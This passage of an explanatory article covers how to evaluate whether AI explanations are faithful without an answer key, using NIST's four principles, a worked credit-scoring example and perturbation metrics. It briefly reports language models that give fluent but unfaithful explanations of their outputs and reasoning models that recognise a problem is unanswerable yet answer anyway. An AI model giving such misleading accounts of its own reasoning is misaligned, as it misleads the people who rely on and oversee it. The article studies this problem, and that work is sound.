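# Evaluating the accuracy of AI explanations without reference labels

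## What an explanation claims, and why there is usually no answer key

Banks use AI systems to decide on loans, doctors use them to read scans, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these systems are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from past examples. Those rules can consist of millions of numbers that no person could follow. The field of explainable AI tries to give reasons for what such models do. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process.

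Under that definition, an explanation can give the wrong reasons. For example, a lender's software can refuse an applicant because of one item in their record but cite a different item in the refusal letter. Checking whether the cited reasons led to the refusal is hard because usually nobody has a list of the correct reasons.

### The forms explanations take

A model's input consists of features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel in a photograph. The most common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each feature a score for its influence on the output. For images and text, these scores usually appear as a heat map, with the influential pixels or words in stronger colours.

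Selected features, a cruder form of explanation, are a few parts of the input given as the reasons, with no numbers attached. People often get them by computing an attribution first and keeping the top few entries (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. The NIST report gives the example that if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. One decision can have many very different counterfactuals, and a system usually shows only one.

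A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original and serves as its explanation. It may imitate the original on all inputs or only near one input. LIME, a widely used program, imitates the original near one input. It queries the original at many nearby points, fits a simple formula to the outputs, and takes an attribution from the formula.

Finally, there are written reasons, which can come from a clerk, a template, a second model that produces explanations, or the system itself if it is a language model.

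Explanations in any of these forms can also be classified in two ways. A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after its training, whereas a self-interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) gives an example of each combination. A decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, is global and self-interpretable. A shallow model that has learned to copy a deep neural network is global and post hoc, and a heat map for one picture is local and post hoc. The paper's local and self-interpretable example is attention weights, numbers inside some neural networks that govern how strongly the network draws on each part of its input.

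The last example is now in doubt. Yang and colleagues held that self-interpretable explanations are faithful by nature. (Researchers usually say "faithfulness" for what NIST calls explanation accuracy.) Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, answered that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their main example was attention, whose weights researchers had treated as built-in explanations until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on them. The older view still seems right for a small decision tree, since a person can follow the branches to the output.

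### Accurate, correct and convincing

Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy, which is how correctly an explanation reflects the reason for an output or the process behind it, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Either can be high when the other is low. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, recall a case in which an image classifier used a watermark on some of the training images as a shortcut. If such a classifier labels a photograph of an animal correctly because of the watermark, a heat map that highlights the animal is inaccurate, even though the label is right and a sound classifier would rely on the animal. A heat map that highlights the watermark may look absurd, but it is accurate and is the one a developer needs to see.

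Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines the term so that it depends neither on the model being correct nor on the explanation being faithful. An explanation can even help people without being faithful, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a heat map over a text highlights random content words whenever the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions with the heat map than without it, even though the highlighting had no connection with what the model used.

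The case is fictional, but the same effect can occur whenever how good the explanations look correlates, even weakly, with how often the model is right. So if users perform better with an explanation, that is evidence that it is useful, but not that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg say this could do real damage if, for example, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

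Written reasons carry the same risk. A generator trained on explanations written by people learns to imitate them, and nothing in that training ties its sentences to the computation of the model it describes. The problem has persisted since the systems of 2020. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations that influenced the output.

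### Why the reference labels are missing

Decision accuracy is easy to measure in principle. A bank can take past loans, look up who repaid, and count how often the model was right. The obvious way to measure the accuracy of explanations would be to ask experts to mark the correct reasons in a few thousand cases, then score each explanation using those marks as reference labels.

Experts, though, can mark only what ought to matter. A radiologist can outline the tumour in a scan but cannot know whether the model used the tumour or a ruler lying next to it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to supply the labels, they would not need the explanation. They add that human labels are least reliable on the model's mistakes, where its reasons are most likely to differ from what anyone would consider good reasons.

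Researchers have used such labels anyway. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) complain that image explanations in particular are often judged good if they pick out the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. Some tests paste an irrelevant object into a picture and expect a good explanation to give it zero importance. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue that such a test assumes the network ignored the pasted object. If the network did use it, the test would score a false explanation above an accurate one.

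The developer has every number in the model and can run the model on any input. This gives the developer the model's full behaviour, but in a form no one can read. An explanation is a short statement about that behaviour. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that the true working mechanism of a model trained on natural data is rarely available, and that uncovering it is arguably what explanation methods are for. The exceptions are mainly models that researchers build so that they know the reasons in advance.

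The problem got its name in 2019, when papers by Yang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both put "without ground truth" in their titles, though they meant somewhat different things by it. Yang and colleagues stressed that no common standard of quality would suit all readers. The engineers of a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation, for example, while its driver has time only for a short one. This is largely a point about whether the recipient understands the explanation, which NIST calls meaningfulness. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure accuracy, but their measure assumes an answer key, since it takes one attribution method, Shapley values, as the standard and scores other methods by their distance from it.

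Without an answer key, disagreements between explanations stay unresolved. Rawal and colleagues ran four attribution methods on a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. According to SHAP, a popular method, the patient's body mass index counted against diabetes, while according to Integrated Gradients, another popular method, it counted in favour. The scores alone don't show which method is right, or whether both could be right because they measure different things.

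### The model or the world

"Ground truth" is ambiguous in another way. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two senses. The true reasons can be the features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data, such as whatever makes borrowers default, or the features that influenced the model's output, even if the model has picked up a spurious pattern. The paper adopts the second sense, which NIST's explanation accuracy also requires.

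Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how much attributions for the same model can differ. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then computed attributions with two methods, which differ in how they fill in the value of a feature treated as unknown. The first ignores any correlation with the known features, and it gave body mass index no credit. The second fills in values that typically occur with the known ones. Because heavier people tend to have larger waists, it gave body mass index credit even though the model never used it.

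Chen and colleagues argue that each way has its use. They trained a model to predict loan default on data from the lending site LendingClub, then reset up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The model's estimate of risk fell much faster with the ranking that ignores correlations, which was almost guaranteed because the test measured the model's own output. They also took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The ranking that follows correlations recovered more of the 40. This is more useful to a biologist, who wants to find the genes that matter, not the ones a particular model happened to pick from a correlated group.

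Haufe and colleagues go further and hold that being true to the model is not enough for most of what people want from explanations. Their simplest example has a target Y, an unrelated nuisance quantity X₂, and a measurement X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model, X₁ + X₂, recovers Y exactly. It gives both inputs the same weight, although X₂ carries no information about Y by itself and only helps by removing the nuisance from X₁. Similarly, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model might use age to correct for the way blood pressure rises over a lifetime. Most common attribution methods assign importance to features like these, and a doctor who sees age in the explanation may conclude that it is a risk factor.

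This is a good objection to a careless reading of attributions, but a weaker one to the second sense of ground truth. Changing X₂ in the input while leaving X₁ alone changes the output, so the attribution is correct as a description of the model. The doctor's mistake is to read it as a description of the disease. But people act on the explanations they receive, and a refused borrower who changes something the model weighs may be no less likely to default. What an explanation can aim for also depends on access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for outsiders who can see a model's data and predictions but cannot query it, and concedes that they can only aim to be true to the data.

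### A small loan model

Even complete knowledge of a model does not produce a single answer key. A miniature credit model, adapted from an example by Shanklin and colleagues, is enough to show it. The model scores applicants for the risk of default, and a high score means refusal. One refused applicant has four adverse factors: a short credit history, high utilization (most of the available credit is in use), a delinquency (a late or missed payment) and several recent inquiries by other lenders. Write H, U, D and I for the four, with the value 1 if the factor is adverse and 0 if it is not:

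score = base + 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I

Short history and high utilization add 4 to the score only when both are present. Delinquency always adds 3, and inquiries always add 2.5. The refused applicant scores 9.5 higher than an approved applicant who has none of the four.

The score is in log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, log-odds of 4 correspond to about 98%, and −4 to about 2%. Credit models often use this scale because effects can simply be added on it: 3 more points multiply the odds by about 20 wherever the applicant starts, while the change in probability depends on the starting point. (The effects here are larger than life, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

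Two attributions for this applicant are:

| | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution A: Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Attribution B: effect of removing each factor alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint gain among players. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount they add to the total when they join. Each player's credits are then averaged over every possible order of joining. In the loan model, the players are the factors, and a factor joins when its value switches from the approved applicant's to the refused applicant's. The four factors can join in 24 orders. History adds nothing in the 12 orders where it joins before utilization and the full 4 in the 12 where it joins after, so its average is 2. Utilization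 also averages 2, for the same reason. Delinquency and inquiries add 3 and 2.5 in every order.

The values in A add up to exactly the 9.5 that needs explaining, a property that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call efficiency in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Kinds of Shapley value differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Baseline Shapley, the kind used here, substitutes that feature's value from one reference case. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the bank Wells Fargo, proposed it for explaining credit denials and noted that the task is straightforward when factors don't interact.

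If the approved applicant used as the reference also had high utilization, history would get the whole 4 and utilization 0, but the total would still be 9.5. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the general point that an exact sum does not show that the reference is appropriate.

Attribution B comes from a simpler procedure that sets one factor to its harmless value, leaves the other three unchanged, and measures how far the score falls. Setting either history or utilization to its harmless value removes their joint effect, so the score falls by 4 in each case. B therefore counts the joint effect twice, which is why it adds up to 13.5. With another kind of interaction, the procedure undercounts the joint effect. If the 4 points applied whenever either factor was adverse, changing one alone would not lower the score, and B would give both factors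 0.

Both attributions describe the model correctly. A divides the 9.5 points into shares, and each entry in B predicts what happens if the applicant corrects that one thing. A reader who confuses the two will draw wrong conclusions. Someone who reads A as a forecast will expect a longer credit history to lower the score by 2 points, when it would lower it by 4. Someone who adds B's entries for history and utilization will expect fixing both to lower the score by 8 points, when it would lower it by 4. If the bank may name only two reasons, it would name delinquency and inquiries under A, but history and utilization under B. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an attribution or a list of selected features does not by itself determine what is being claimed. Someone has to decide what the numbers mean before anyone can check them.

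## The four principles NIST proposed for explainable AI

NIST, a measurement institute, took up AI explanations as something that people would need to measure. Its report, NISTIR 8312, proposes four nonbinding principles for explainable systems. The system should give an explanation, the intended recipient should be able to understand it, the explanation should be accurate, and the system should stay within its knowledge limits, meaning that it works only where its designers intended and only when it is confident enough.

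### From draft to final report

The principles started in face recognition. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (February 2020) already listed four, though it called the second "Interpretable" instead of "Meaningful". Its definition of explanation accuracy requires that users find explanations understandable, meaningful and acceptable, but not that the explanations be true. This looks like a mistake, since the definition has nothing to do with accuracy.

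*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, August 2020) extended the principles to AI in general. NIST took comments until 15 October, and its *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists more than fifty submissions from banks, insurers, software companies, academics and private individuals. A three-day online workshop in January 2021 had 563 attendees. According to the summary by NIST (2021), participants thought the right way to validate an explanation would depend on its audience and on the stage of the system's life. The final report came out in September 2021.

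ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020) reprints the draft's one-sentence definitions. Set beside the final ones, they differ in small words that change a good deal:

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems deliver evidence or reasons "for all outputs" | A system "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons "for outputs and/or processes" |
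| Meaningful | Explanations are "understandable to individual users" | Explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)" |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the system's process "for generating the output" | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output "and/or accurately reflects the system's process" |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, "or" when it is confident enough | The system operates only in the conditions its designers intended "and" when it is confident enough |

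The new wording of the first principle gave Google (2020) much of what it had asked for. Google objected that "all outputs" seemed to require every system to explain every output, which may be impossible for a deep neural network. In some contexts it preferred a general account of how the system works, such as a model card (a short document on a model's design, limitations and proper uses). It also thought the original wording implied that every AI system needs explaining, even though someone who dislikes a film recommendation can simply scroll past it. The final report covers processes as well as outputs and accepts that some AI systems may not need explanations.

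The word "contains" loosens the principle further, because the system no longer has to show its explanation to anyone at the time. The biometrics paper had described such a case, in which a company smartphone unlocks by face recognition and gives its user no explanation, but stores one for the company's security auditors.

The phrase "individual users" in the second principle was ambiguous. Microsoft (2020) asked whether a "user" was the person making a decision with the system or the person affected by it. In lending, these are the loan officer and the applicant, who need different explanations. The replacement, "intended consumer(s)," can cover either, but someone still has to specify which one the lender means.

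NIST also changed its test for whether an explanation is meaningful. Haga and Vickers (2020), of the Institute for Defense Analyses, quoted the draft as saying that an explanation generally passes if a user can understand it "and/or it is useful to complete a task". They wanted a name such as "user understanding", because an ordinary reader would assume that a meaningful explanation is also accurate. NIST kept the name but dropped usefulness from the test, leaving only the recipient's understanding. This was an improvement, since the heat map that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong would have passed the draft's test just for helping people make better decisions.

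Several commenters complained that the draft defined an output as the result of a query, which left out self-driving cars and other systems that act without a query. The final definition includes actions and gives a self-driving car's navigation as an example.

NIST's final definitions did not adopt three requests that Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020) made in comments for the AI company Truera. They wanted explanations to identify the features that drive a prediction and separate them from features that are only correlated with it. They wanted the Meaningful principle to require explanations thorough enough to justify the prediction. They also wanted the discussion of knowledge limits to mention calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right.

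IEEE (2020), the engineers' association, expected NIST's draft to show how to measure explanations with the principles. It asked NIST to define "accuracy" fully and to rewrite or delete a section on how well people explain themselves. NIST kept the section and did not define accuracy more fully, but it did act on a smaller complaint that the draft's five types of explanation overlapped and were circular. The final report replaces them with a discussion of purposes and styles, although its abstract still mentions "five categories of explanation".

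### How the principles depend on one another

A system satisfies the Explanation principle by giving any explanation, whether or not it is correct, informative or intelligible. Boggs (2020), of the defence contractor Leidos, called this a weak principle because it amounts to a yes-or-no attribute, and suggested replacing it with something like "completeness". But NIST uses it as a precondition for the other three principles, which the final report's diagram shows as properties of the explanation.

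Refusal letters from the small loan model show what each principle adds. Suppose a letter gives the applicant's low income as the reason, but the model never uses income. The lender has given an explanation and the applicant understands it, so the letter satisfies Explanation and Meaningful but not Explanation Accuracy. A letter that prints the full formula, with its log-odds and its product of two factors, is accurate but will mean nothing to most applicants.

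The knowledge limits principle fits the diagram less well because it concerns the decision more than the explanation. If the lender built the model for individual applicants and a company applies, a letter can explain the calculation accurately and in plain words even though the system should not have made the decision. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the other three principles assume a system working within its proper scope.

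NIST also says that accuracy and meaningfulness interact. In one example, a professor of neuroscience describes a new finding in full technical detail to a colleague, gives an undergraduate the main points, and gives friends and parents another version. In another, the US National Weather Service uses the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" to tell people what to do and, very briefly, why. The alert omits the reasons for declaring the warning, so by some measures it would not be highly accurate. But a longer message would take more time to read, and fewer people would understand it.

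These examples stretch the word "accuracy". The tornado warning is incomplete but true, while the letter about low income is false. Phillips and colleagues quote a researcher, Weller, who compares faithfulness to the courtroom oath to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". The tornado warning and the professor's simpler versions fall short only of "the whole truth", as does a short refusal letter that names delinquency and recent inquiries. Keeping the letter short doesn't justify naming income instead.

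Google argued in its comment that a meaningful explanation often has to simplify, generalise or use an analogy, and so may not satisfy the accuracy principle if it is read literally. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, and a literal account of how they produced one output would be incomprehensible. An analogy can be false in its details and still give the reader a roughly correct idea. NIST's answer is to allow "flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics", but that phrase sets no limit on how much falsehood a simplification may contain. This is probably the part of IEEE's request for a definition that most needed an answer.

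### What "and/or" leaves open

An explanation appears to satisfy the final version of the accuracy principle if it accurately reflects either the reason for a particular output or the system's process. Phillips and colleagues define process broadly as the system's procedures, design and workflow, including its documentation and information about the data that went into it.

A lender could therefore tell every refused applicant that its model weighs credit history, utilization, delinquencies and recent inquiries, and that it learned its weights from past loans. This would accurately describe the process and satisfy the second half. But the applicant would not learn which of the four factors counted against them, and an applicant with a spotless payment record would get the same letter as one with a delinquency. The draft's wording, which tied accuracy to the process "for generating the output",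 is harder to satisfy with a general description.

The looser wording is useful because some people need an explanation of the process. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a lender trained its model on suitable data can't learn that from the reasons for one refusal. But the principle doesn't specify who should get which kind of explanation, so a lender can explain only the process to a rejected applicant and still claim to have met the principle.

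Even the first half leaves room for dispute. Attributions A and B are both correct about the same refusal, and nothing in the principle favours either, even though the phrase "the reason for generating the output" suggests there is only one.

### What NIST says about measurement

When the draft came out, Jonathon Phillips, who led the project, said in NIST's news release, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

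Burt and Hall (2020) wrote *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper* for bnh.ai, a law firm that advises companies on AI. They reported that organisations feared spending years and millions of dollars on explaining their models' decisions, only to learn that their technique was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it. In their view, NIST's draft came "tantalizingly close" to helping but contained nothing concrete on how to assess an explanation's accuracy. They said that if NIST thought studies with human subjects were the best method available, it should say so.

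They also described how, in their own work, they simulated data in which they knew what drove the outcomes and checked whether an explanation method identified it. Where a lender already had explanations from an older, more transparent model, they used those as a baseline. They also made small changes to the model or the data to see whether the explanations stayed much the same. Simulated data provides the known answers that are otherwise missing, but a method that succeeds on it may still fail on the lender's real model. The other two methods give weaker evidence of accuracy, since a new model may rely on different factors from the old one, and a stable explanation can still be wrong.

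Microsoft, by contrast, argued that a metric for explanation accuracy could apply only in a very narrow context, and that universal metrics were impractical because situations and audiences differ so much.

The final report was closer to Microsoft's position. It surveys many published measures, such as deleting the features an explanation marks as important or asking people to predict the system's output, and it includes at least one paper that Burt and Hall had listed as missing. It doesn't recommend any measure over the others or set a passing score. Phillips and colleagues write that metrics for explanation accuracy "may not be universal or absolute".

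The loan model partly supports this caution. A metric that rewards adding up to exactly 9.5 would pass A and fail B, while one that checks the effect of correcting a single factor would do the reverse. Still, without requiring a universal metric, NIST could have asked a lender to state what its numbers mean and report a test of that claim. As it is, two lenders with very different evidence, or none, can both say they follow the accuracy principle, and nobody can show from the report alone that either is wrong. NIST says on the project's web page, *AI Research* (2020), that it intends to write a measurement guide to AI systems, but it no longer updates the page.

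### Knowledge limits and how to test them

Phillips and colleagues describe two ways a system can reach its knowledge limits. First, an input can lie outside the system's domain, as when someone gives a bird classifier a photograph of an apple. The classifier should reply that it found no bird. Second, the input can be of the right kind, but the system's confidence in its best answer can fall below a chosen threshold. If a photograph of a bird is blurred, the classifier should reply that it found a bird but can't identify it. NIST counts a reply like the one to the apple photograph as both an answer and an explanation.

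The most important change here is from "or" to "and". Under the draft's wording, either condition was enough, so the classifier could guess the species of a hopelessly blurred bird because it was designed to classify birds, and it could call the apple a robin if it was 99% sure. NIST plainly did not want the first guess, since Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) quotes the agency's caveat that a system with too little confidence should withhold its decision. The final wording requires both conditions, which rules out both guesses.

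Boggs argued that the blurred photograph was a poor example because the picture lacks information, whereas the example should show a system that lacks knowledge. Boggs's own example was a sharp photograph of a species that the classifier had never learned. This doesn't fit neatly into either of NIST's two cases, since the picture does show a bird and the classifier may be confident that it is some other species. NIST kept its two original cases.

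Confidence is generally a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. The loan formula produces a score for any four values of 0 or 1. A company with all four adverse factors gets the same score as a person with all four, and the score doesn't show that the lender never tested the model on companies. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, similarly noted that classifiers that learn from examples implicitly treat every input as belonging to one of the classes they have learned. A single probability also mixes different kinds of uncertainty, so it can't distinguish an input on the border between two classes from one unlike anything in the training data.

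The institute considered knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles. NIST's report has no section on evaluating knowledge limits, citing "limited work" on the subject. That reason is hard to accept because the institute's comment had listed several relevant fields of research, including detecting inputs unlike the training data.

One standard test examines abstention, or declining to answer. To test limits of domain, testers mix suitable and unsuitable inputs, then count how often the system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it should answer. They need both counts because a system that declined every input would have no errors of the first kind.

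For limits of confidence, testers check whether the cases that the system declines are the ones it would have got wrong. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. The testers then let it decline the 200 cases in which it is least confident. If those 200 included 60 of the 100 errors, the system now makes 40 errors in 800 cases, or 5%. Declining 200 cases at random would have left the rate at about 10%, so the system's confidence helps identify its errors. How many cases to decline is a separate choice, which depends on the consequences of an error and on who handles the declined cases.

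Calibration is the other standard test. Testers group cases by the probability the system gave and compare that probability with how often the outcome occurred. If a credit model gives 1,000 borrowers log-odds of −4, or about a 2% chance of default, then about 20 of them should default. If 100 do, the model is badly overconfident about that group. Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 10% of all borrowers default and a model gives everyone a 10% chance, its calibration is perfect, but its predictions don't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

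Hyatt (2020) suggested that a well-calibrated estimate could sometimes replace declining to answer. Given a blurred photo of a bird, a classifier might still list the most likely species with a probability for each, and rule out others. Hyatt argued that people take calculated risks on imperfect knowledge all the time, and that a partial answer can serve them better than none. This seems right for a birdwatcher or a risk analyst, who can act on a range of possibilities. The final definition did not include the suggestion.

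Language models have made abstention more pressing because people can ask them anything. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading language models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details, and questions that relied on outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Reasoning fine-tuning, which trains a model to work through a problem before answering, made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects such models are explicitly trained on. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not hold for current ones.

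A follow-up paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. NIST's principle requires a system both to identify its limits and to declare them, and these models did the first better than the second.

All these tests need reference labels for decisions, though not for explanations. An abstention benchmark needs labels showing which questions have no answer, and a bank checking calibration needs to know who repaid. But the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can check calibration directly only for those it approved.

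### People as the baseline

Before judging machines, Phillips and colleagues ask how well people meet the same principles when they explain their own decisions. People readily give explanations, but putting their reasons into words can make their decisions worse. In research on detecting lies, for example, people judge more accurately when researchers measure their impressions indirectly than when researchers ask them directly who is lying. Other people also often misunderstand the explanations. A study of forensic evidence found that most types of explanation experts give to juries are misleading or easy to confuse.

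People have a mixed record on knowledge limits. Most misjudge their ability relative to others, and experts are often poor at predicting their own accuracy. But a person's confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether that decision is right.

People do worst on the accuracy principle. Psychologists use the term "introspection illusion" for the mistaken belief that we can find out why we made a decision by looking inward. Some of the evidence comes from studies of choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have not received what they chose, and then give reasons for choosing what they received.

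*Magic at the Marketplace* (2010) describes one such study, which Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues ran at a supermarket tasting stand. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked the one they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers before the shoppers sampled their choice again and explained it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the two products were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

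The researchers had no way of knowing why a shopper had preferred the cinnamon-apple jam, but they could still identify an invented explanation. A shopper who praised the grapefruit as the jam they had picked was explaining a choice they had never made. Studies like this show that people can invent reasons without noticing, and that these reasons sound sincere. The studies don't measure how often people do this when nobody has deceived them.

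Phillips and colleagues conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions are "largely unreliable" and that this gives a benchmark for AI systems. IEEE had objected that the draft's review was one-sided. It said the review ignored evidence from legal practice and research on expert decisions that people can explain themselves accurately in some contexts and when they follow certain practices. Haga and Vickers proposed comparing machines with people whose job is to explain things, such as teachers and journalists. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would take "benchmark" to mean an acceptable standard, and asked NIST to state explicitly that it was not. The final report still calls human performance a benchmark and doesn't include that warning, but it notes that people disagree about whether machines should match humans or do much better.

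The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a human loan officer's stated reasons are always the real ones. It is a poor excuse for a machine's false reasons, because an applicant who acts on a false reason is harmed just as much whoever gave it. It also leaves out the advantage that a bank can rerun its model on the same application with one item changed as often as it likes, which it can't do with a loan officer who remembers the original.

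## Accuracy tested by changing the input

A bank can test an explanation of a refusal without a reference label by changing the application and rerunning its model. Attribution B gives delinquency a value of 3, which implies that the refused applicant's score would fall by 3 without the delinquency. The bank can delete the delinquency from the application and run the model again. If the score falls by 3, that value is right.

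In a perturbation test, the tester changes part of the input and compares the model's response with what the explanation implies, so the model's own outputs replace the missing labels. Most automatic tests of accuracy work this way, though their details differ considerably. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automatic measures of explanation quality, including stability and simplicity as well as accuracy, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

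Shanklin and colleagues divide the perturbation measures by what they test. Some check whether an attribution's numbers match the changes in the model's score. Others remove the features named in the explanation to see whether the output depended on them, or keep only those features to see whether they support the output on their own.

### Matching the numbers

The best-known check on the numbers is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. The tester picks a change to the input, works out from the attribution how far the score should fall, runs the model to see how far it does fall, and squares the difference. Averaging over many changes gives

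infidelity = average of ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

where f(x) is the model's score for the input x, I is the change (the amount subtracted from each feature), and φᵢ is the attribution for feature i. Lower is better, and 0 means that the attribution predicted every change exactly.

In the loan model, removing a factor changes it from 1 to 0, so the implied fall is the sum of the removed factors' attributions. A and B are both right about delinquency and inquiries, so any error comes from history and utilization:

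| Removed from this pair | Actual fall | Fall implied by A | Fall implied by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short history only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization only | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 8 |

There are 16 ways to choose which of the four factors to remove, counting "none" and "all", and each row covers four of them. Over all 16, the squared errors average 2 for A and 4 for B, so A looks more accurate. If the tester removes only one factor at a time, B makes no errors, so its infidelity is 0, while A's is still 2.

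Yeh and colleagues prove that this result holds beyond the example. When the tester removes one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is always the effect of removing each feature alone, which is how B was made. When the tester removes subsets of features, with most weight on the very small and very large ones, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity, as in A. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which attribution scores best.

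Some choices of change make the test too easy to pass. If the tester only removes all the inputs at once, any attribution with the right total has an infidelity of 0, even one that gives all 9.5 points to recent inquiries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this check on the total among the measures of faithfulness in use, and notes that methods designed to add up correctly pass it trivially.

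An attribution with the lowest possible infidelity can still have wrong entries. For the loan applicant, the attribution with the lowest infidelity over the 16 subsets differs from both A and B. It gives 2.4 each to history and utilization, 3.4 to delinquency and 2.9 to inquiries, and its infidelity is 1.2. But removing delinquency lowers the score by exactly 3, whatever else the tester removes, so 3.4 is too high. The entry for inquiries is also too high, and both overstatements offset unavoidable errors in the entries for history and utilization.

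Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead of squared errors. The tester fixes a number of features to remove, draws random subsets S of that size, and sets the features in each subset to baseline values, such as the averages in the training data. The measure is

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

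taken across the subsets, with 1 as the best possible result. Because a correlation ignores scale, an attribution with every number ten times too large scores the same as the original, whereas infidelity would penalise it heavily. The size of the subsets matters too. For the loan applicant, removing one factor at a time gives B a perfect 1 and A −0.75. Removing two at a time gives A 0.45 and B −0.34.

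A tester can try every subset of four factors, but an image has far too many subsets to try them all. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) computes the correlation for pictures with about 150,000 colour values, using 100 random subsets of 7,526 values each. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may give a poor estimate.

Both groups also measure sensitivity by changing the input very slightly and comparing the explanations rather than the outputs. Low sensitivity means that the explanation is stable, but it doesn't show that the explanation is accurate. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for every input has a perfect sensitivity of 0. They also found that a moderate amount of averaging over nearby inputs usually lowered an explanation's infidelity as well as its sensitivity.

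### Removing the named features, or keeping only them

A refusal letter usually names reasons without numbers, so there is nothing to correlate. For selected features like these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven collections of text, proposed two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the selected words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the selected words alone)

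Here f is the probability that the model assigns to its original answer. If the model relied on the selected words, deleting them should lower f a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. If those words are enough for the answer, f should fall little when the model is given only them. Low sufficiency is therefore good, even though the name suggests the opposite.

For the loan model it is better to use log-odds, because a fall in probability would depend on the base.

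| Two reasons named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, delinquency | 7 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency, recent inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, high utilization | 4 | 5.5 |

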